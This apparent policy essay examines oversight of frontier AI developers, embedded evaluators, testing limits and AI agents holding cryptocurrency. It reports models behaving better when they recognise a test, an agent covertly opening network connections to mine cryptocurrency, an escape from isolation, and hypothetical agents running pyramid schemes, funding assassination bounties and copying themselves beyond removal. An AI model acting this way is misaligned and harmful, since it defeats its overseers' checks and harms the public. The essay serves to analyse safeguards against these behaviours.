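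Apollo Research has a team of six, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that the evaluators also cannot read Slack, the messaging service employees use to talk to each other. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised more.

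### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. US regulators permanently station examiners at the largest banks to read internal records, question managers and track risks from month to month. In 2012 one federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) finds the comparison with bank supervision absurd, objecting that Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. METR has about 35 employees, accepts valuable free access to the models it evaluates, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with such ties to a client would normally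 have to decline to audit that client.

The complaint about power is the most important of these. Bank examiners can demand any record, fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its managers. An embedded evaluator can only publish and, at OpenAI, complain to a board committee. But bank examiners usually have to keep their findings secret. METR reported publicly that Anthropic may have crossed one of its own thresholds, whereas a bank's customers rarely learn anything comparable until the bank is in trouble.

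The complaint about staffing is weaker than it looks. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, and the OCC had one examiner for every 4,000 of them. Even if Anthropic employed 10,000 people, six evaluators would be one for every 1,700. A stronger objection is that AI agents now do much of the work, and six people cannot read everything they produce. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem after a single incident.

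Who pays for an inspection matters less than whether the inspected company can choose the inspector. Banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees, and this works tolerably well because a bank can't withhold the money from an examiner it dislikes. Banks can sometimes switch regulators, though. In March 2007, months before it nearly collapsed, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to one with a reputation for leniency. AI companies can choose their evaluators freely. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars in this kind of work over five years. If Anthropic uses part of its billion to pay Accenture for evaluations, Accenture will have a strong reason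 not to upset Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The obvious solution would be a levy on all frontier developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators.

Even supervisors with legal power and resident staff can miss problems or fail to get them fixed. JPMorgan lost more than 6 billion dollars in 2012 on trades that its examiners had failed to question in time, partly because the bank gave them incomplete information. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. An evaluator therefore needs both access and clear rules about when a finding must lead to action.

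### What companies have to do now

Three sets of rules apply to the largest developers in the EU and the United States.

| | Covers | Outside inspection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at $10^{25}$ FLOP | The European Commission can evaluate a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
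| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An auditor whom the company hires | None |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it and restrict its sale, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). This is the closest thing AI has to bank supervision. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes.

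California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. It sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply more easily with a weak plan than with an ambitious one. An earlier bill would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

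OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates at first, but the companies agreed some in December:

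- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover the Hugging Face attack. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still not have a completed audit until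 well into 2027 or later.

### Tests that miss things

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that shows none may still have one if the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One general reason is that a test stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it, and harder tests take longer to build and check.

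Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of tasks. If testers run $n$ tasks like those in real use and see no misbehaviour, they can be 95 per cent confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 tests with no misbehaviour, $p$ could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, and a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could have 3,000 failures a day.

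It gets worse if models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of testing and oversight affects how models behave. If a model recognises a share $q$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others are informative, and the limit becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

If the model recognises nine tests out of ten, 1,000 clean results show only that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 per cent of ordinary tasks. Testers could make up for this by running ten times as many tests, unless the model recognises every one.

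Embedded evaluators can partly get round the problem by looking at records of real work inside the company, where a model has less reason to expect a test. Researchers also want to examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic has put more effort into this than most. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of how a model worked had proven difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are doing better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment is unusually candid, given that the team has reason to promote its own tools. It leaves the final claim in the safety case above, that the company could detect a model's bad intentions, without firm support.

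Elham Tabassi, who led the US standards agency's work on AI risk management, has called for scientifically valid measurement. A valid test should measure what its name suggests, give a similar result when someone else repeats it, and come with an accurate margin of error. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. They are right that access isn't enough, since inspectors who have it can still run a bad test. Many of the other safeguards depend on better measurement too. Amodei's capability thresholds, for example, would have little effect if nobody could tell when a model had crossed one.

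### Small companies and open models

Big companies can afford safeguards more easily than small ones. Apollo Research's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years of work. If each person costs 300,000 dollars a year, the staff alone would cost 600,000 dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI but painful for a start-up. This is a good argument for exempting small developers, as California partly does, but it does not justify omitting safeguards for frontier models. A start-up that trains a model as dangerous as GPT-6.2 Astra will have spent far more than 600,000 dollars on chips.

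Safeguards are harder to maintain on models with openly released weights. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and monitors, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall it afterwards. Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore protect the public from a dangerous capability only until someone releases an open model that has it.

Some safeguards can still work after a model's weights are released. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data, with little loss of other abilities. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. However, the models were small, and they could still use such information if a user included it in a request. The method is also less promising for hacking, because hacking draws on the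 same knowledge as ordinary programming. For the most dangerous abilities, the only dependable safeguard is to test a model before release and keep the weights private if it fails. This amounts to a permanent halt on releasing that model, and making every developer observe it would take law or international agreement.

### Whether safety work excuses racing

Some critics think safeguards make matters worse by giving companies an excuse to keep developing AI. A company can point to its evaluators, its monitors and its safety case while it trains the next model as fast as its rivals do. Gyges calls the METR arrangement a "fig leaf".

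Amodei argues that good practice spreads through competition. In his second essay, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects through customers and the press. This is only his own account, but it is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

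The history of embedded evaluators gives him some support. Two months after Altman matched Amodei's commitment, OpenAI had signed up four respectable organisations, which it probably would not have done without Anthropic's example. But the terms were much weaker than the promise. Companies have a reason to copy what outsiders can see, and most people see the announcement but not the rules on redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own priorities and principles for assessors. One of them would give a company time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible for a security flaw but less so for a broken promise.

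Competition would do more to encourage openness if evaluators published the terms of their access to AI companies. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators, and will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If every evaluator did this, a researcher choosing between two job offers could compare the companies' openness directly. Competition would still not influence a developer that does not care what researchers or customers think.

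The charge that safeguards excuse a race is hardest to answer when a warning has no consequences. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Four days later, the company released a more capable model. The release may well have been safe, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next big training run at the end of the month, but the company alone decided what the warning meant. Safeguards are a credible alternative to a pause only if a bad evaluation result can stop the work, and so far evaluators can only report that the company has continued.

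## AI agents that hold cryptocurrency

Most of the halts that worked relied on an order to somebody who could obey it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable, and prosecutors could charge the developers of Tornado Cash. AI agents that hold cryptocurrency could eventually leave the authorities with nobody to order. Such an agent can pay for computing power without a bank account, which makes it harder to switch off. It can also write and publish smart contracts, so police may find no human programmer to arrest. These agents still depend on people to keep them running.

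### How an agent gets a wallet

An agent acts through tools, which are programs its language model calls by writing a short instruction. To give an agent a wallet, a developer adds a tool that has access to a private key. For example, the model writes an instruction to send 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), and the tool signs the transaction and submits it. Another tool can publish a smart contract in the same way. The exchange Coinbase offers an open-source kit of these tools. Anyone or anything with the key can use a wallet, whereas banks want to know which person or company owns an account.

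In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his agent Lobstar Wilde a Twitter account and a wallet containing 50,000 dollars. He describes the result in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. The agent regularly sent a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to people who begged from it online. Then a software error crashed its session, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed sending tokens to people who begged, but it had lost track of the 5 per cent.

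When a stranger asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, the agent bought tokens worth roughly that much and checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all 52 million tokens, worth about 450,000 dollars. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values them at 441,000 dollars. Both figures probably exaggerate the loss, because selling 5 per cent of such a small currency would push its price down. The transfer did not involve a hacker, and no bank could reverse it.

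### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that cryptocurrency lets agents do harm in ways that ordinary money does not. A 2026 revision added Lobstar Wilde's mishap as evidence, though it puts the intended tip at 100 dollars. In the paper's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which passes new members' joining fees to earlier members. If each member has to recruit two more to make a profit, over half the members are always in the bottom layer, and they lose their money when recruitment stops.

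Marino and Juels name three kinds of harm:

- Autonomy: nobody can block the payments or delete the contract. It may keep taking money from new victims after someone has shut down the agent.
- Anonymity: the ledger shows an address, but not which agent is behind it or whether it is an agent at all. Investigators may not know what to switch off, or how many other agents are running similar schemes.
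- Automaticity: a smart contract can guarantee payment to a stranger who meets its conditions. In the example, the agent uses its proceeds to bet on the deaths of politicians and then offers a bounty for killing them. The killer would not have to trust the agent, or even know that it was one.

The pyramid scheme is the most realistic part, because people have already run one. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged 11 people over Forsage, a scheme built on smart contracts that allegedly raised more than $300 million. Forsage relied on human promoters to find victims, whereas an agent would have to attract them itself. That is plausible, since Lobstar Wilde gained 17,000 followers within days.

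The bounty is further off, because the contract would need a way to tell whether the crime had happened. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey that Juels co-edited, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language model could judge this from news reports. The contract would reach the model through an oracle, a service that supplies blockchains with outside data. The oracle's operator could make the model refuse such requests, but someone else could set up an oracle without that safeguard. Juels is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles, so he has some interest in solutions that rely on them.

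### A moratorium on giving agents access

A government could ban developers from giving AI agents wallets until wallets had adequate safeguards. It would first have to define "agent", because simple trading programs have used blockchains for years. One workable definition is any system in which a language model can cause a transaction without a person's approval.

Large companies would probably comply with a moratorium. Coinbase could stop offering its kit, and wallet companies could remove their built-in agents. But the code is already public, and nobody could tell from the ledger that a hobbyist had connected a model to a wallet at home. A moratorium would therefore mean fewer agents with wallets and fewer expensive accidents, but it would not stop determined operators.

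A rule against giving agents wallets would be even less effective against agents that obtain access unaided. Creating a wallet takes little more than a random number and some free software, and a capable agent can write any other code it needs. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The rule would not have prevented this. Developers would also have to isolate agents from outside networks, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that such isolation can fail.

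*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes simulations in which agents that needed energy to keep operating produced and traded resources without any economic instructions. The researchers had built the scarcity into the simulations, so this is evidence that agents can work out how to trade when it helps them, not that most agents would seek money.

### How close agents are to supporting themselves

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence for AI agents. A level 1 agent can use tools, but a person pays its costs. A level 2 agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but the company hosting it can still shut it down. A level 3 agent copies itself to new servers faster than people can remove the copies. A level 4 agent also rewrites its own code and strategies as conditions change.

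To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue $E[R]$ has to cover its operating cost $C$ over the same period:

$$E[R] \ge C$$

Here $C$ includes running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about 200 dollars in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that costs about one dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars a week. An agent with that income and that model would have about 32 dollars left for the other costs. The two figures come from different systems, but they suggest that an agent could break even in a narrow line of work.

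Level 3 depends on how long each copy survives. Suppose a copy earns a daily surplus of $m$ dollars, setting up another copy costs $F$ dollars, and hosting companies remove a copy after $D$ days on average. Each copy then pays for

$$\frac{mD}{F}$$

new copies in its lifetime. With a surplus of 10 dollars a day and a set-up cost of 100, copies that last 20 days pay for two successors each, and their number grows. If hosting companies find them within five days, each pays for only half a successor and the agent dies out. Hosting companies therefore don't have to catch every copy, as long as they remove most of them quickly or make new ones expensive to set up.

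Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agent in April 2026. One reason they gave was that the best agents in a 2025 test completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure is now badly out of date, but their concern about reliability over long periods has held up better. Lobstar Wilde had plenty of money, but after its crash it stayed down for more than six hours, until Pash restarted it.

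Existing projects also depend on their creators for servers. Automaton is an open-source agent that is supposed to need no human operator. According to its documentation, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Yet its creator, Sigil, announced a purchase of more servers for the cloud service behind the project. Allen and colleagues report that models can do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers, but have had trouble with identity checks.

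Qu and colleagues expect regulation and control by cloud companies to make self-sovereign agents rarer but not prevent them altogether. They are probably right, since an operator can look for a careless company in another country. They add that a few such agents could still do great harm, as early computer viruses did. Having fewer agents would help, though, because investigators could give each case far more attention.

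### Testing the safeguards on the pyramid scheme

Marino and Juels propose several safeguards for researchers to develop. Some depend on the agent's developer, others on the blockchain or on the off-ramps where people exchange or spend cryptocurrency.

| Safeguard | Depends mainly on | Effect on the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before access | Developer | May reveal that the agent would launch one |
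| Spending limits | Developer | Little, unless they also block new contracts |
| Human co-signature | Developer and operator | Stops it if the person understands and objects |
| Reversible transactions | Blockchain or token issuer | Refunds recent victims |
| Stop function | Developer, through the contract's code | Stops it if the contract includes one |
| Monitoring | Off-ramps and wallet companies | Warns victims and makes the proceeds harder to spend |

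A developer could test an agent by putting it on a practice blockchain, telling it to increase its holdings, and seeing whether it starts a fraud. Marino and Juels would also test whether agents that are not supposed to have wallets can obtain one. These tests are worth doing, but an agent may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Spending limits work best against accidents. *AESP* (2026) sets out a design with eight checks, including a limit per payment and lists of approved addresses and actions. A payment that fails any check goes to a person's device for approval. A limit of 1,000 dollars would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake, but it would not stop the pyramid scheme, because publishing a contract costs little and the money comes from the victims. The list of approved actions is more useful here, since it could leave out publishing contracts.

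Fixed rules can also protect an agent from being tricked. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports 20 trials in which two Claude models operated a wallet. The models avoided most traps without help, but both proposed a deposit into a fake service. A list of approved addresses blocked the deposit. In a scripted version, language models acting as judges let it through. The test was very small, but it supports the advice in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) to put hard limits close to the wallet and leave questions of judgement to other software and people.

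With a co-signature, both the agent and a person must approve the wallet's transactions. An honest operator who understood the contract would refuse to sign. But Marino and Juels worry that agents could persuade people to approve things without looking, and an operator who gets hundreds of requests a day would need little persuasion. Co-signatures also protect the public from operators much less than they protect operators from their agents, because an operator may want the profits.

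Safeguards in a wallet apply only to that wallet. An agent could write a contract that sends the contract's proceeds to a second wallet that has no limits, so the agent's developer has to control which contracts the agent can publish as well as what it can spend.

Reversible transactions would let a victim challenge a payment within a set period before it became final. This would help with thefts and mistakes, which people usually notice quickly. It would help less with pyramid schemes, because members may not realise they have lost their money until recruitment slows, perhaps months later. The token also has to support reversal, and ether and bitcoin do not.

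A stop function would let someone halt the scheme immediately, but an agent trying to defraud people would have no reason to include one. A developer could restrict the agent to approved contract templates in which a person holds the stop key. An agent that had escaped its developer's control could still ignore the templates.

Monitoring is the most promising defence for victims because it works without identifying the agent. Software can recognise a contract that pays old members with new members' money, whoever wrote it, and wallets can warn users before they join. Exchanges can refuse the proceeds, and stablecoin issuers can freeze any held in their coins.

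An agent may not need an exchange, though, because some services already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud companies sell computing power for it, according to Qu and colleagues. A self-funding agent could use these sellers as its off-ramp. Requiring them to verify large or automated customers would target the step that Allen and colleagues say models find difficult. Some honest customers would lose their privacy, so exempting small purchases would make sense.

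### Regulatory blocks and the missing enforcer

Banks and trading firms are also adopting agents, and they have managers and supervisors who can enforce rules. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose overseeing these agents through "regulatory blocks", software modules that firms and regulators could update separately from the AI model. The blocks form four layers:

1. Modules beside each model check its actions and can stop it within milliseconds.
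2. The firm combines data from all its models and enforces its own limits.
3. Regulators run software that looks for patterns across firms.
4. Independent auditors run their own checks.

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate this with spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders it does not intend to carry out. In one simulation, a program trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof. In another, researchers set a spoofing detector against a trading model, which eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. Kurshan and colleagues would place such a detector beside each model. The firm would look for several agents spoofing together, and the regulator would look for the same pattern across firms.

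The layers are sensible because each detects something that the one below cannot. But Kurshan and colleagues assembled the example from separate studies and did not test the four layers together. The design also depends on a firm installing the modules and sending data to a regulator, and the operator of the pyramid scheme would do neither.

*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) identifies this gap in a similar framework that uses penalties to make good behaviour the most profitable choice. These penalties need an authority to impose them, and DeFi has no central operator to do so. Osmond suggests writing penalties into the smart contracts themselves. This could mean making agents pay a deposit that they lose if they break the rules.

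The deposit would have to be very large. If the agent can keep a gain $G$ from cheating, and the contract detects the cheating with probability $p$, the deposit has to exceed $G/p$. A scheme that would raise 1 million dollars, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, would require a deposit of more than 2 million. Few honest users would pay that, and a dishonest agent could choose a service that required no deposit. Osmond also warns that attackers could manipulate the oracles that report violations. Deposits could work for small, easily checked promises, such as delivering data on time, but they are a poor defence against fraud.

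### Who answers for the agent

Under US law, an AI agent with a wallet cannot be held responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Courts therefore have to look for a person or company to hold responsible. Allen and colleagues note that financial law tends to focus on whoever operates a service, and they ask who the operator is when an agent pays for, publishes and runs the service.

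The answer is also unsettled for ordinary payments. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying, and finds that regulation has not caught up. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has called for tougher AI rules as agents enter banking.

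Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. Because people could use this status to avoid blame for an agent they had launched, Qu and colleagues would still hold liable anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent. This liability matters more than the agent's legal status, because a fine has little effect if no court can seize the agent's funds, while the threat of a lawsuit gives its developer a good reason to install spending limits.

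### Controllable blockchains and old crimes

Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are more controllable than their argument implies. Exchanges can identify customers, the public ledger helps investigators, and some contracts have an emergency exit. In 2016, after a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called the DAO, most of the Ethereum network adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money.

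These controls reduce the danger, especially when an agent holds stablecoins or needs an exchange. They do not help much against a contract that holds ether and has no stop function. The 2016 reversal split Ethereum into two currencies, and users are unlikely to accept another reversal for the victims of an ordinary fraud.

Allen and colleagues note that a wallet lets an agent pay for things automatically, but the agent's operator can still turn off the server. Companies can also automate payments through ordinary banks. Claims that a wallet makes an agent independent are therefore wrong at present.

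Marino and Juels respond to the objection that fraud and money laundering on blockchains are old crimes, even when AI agents commit them. They argue that agents can work at a much larger scale, make mistakes and pursue goals that nobody gave them. Scale is the most convincing of these arguments. The SEC charged 11 people in its Forsage case, whereas one person with enough computing power could have agents run hundreds of such schemes at once.

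As long as the operator controls the servers, police still have someone to arrest, and the crime is mostly an old one committed with cheaper labour. The crime becomes a new kind of problem at Qu and colleagues' third level, when agents can replace their own servers and arresting the operator no longer stops them.
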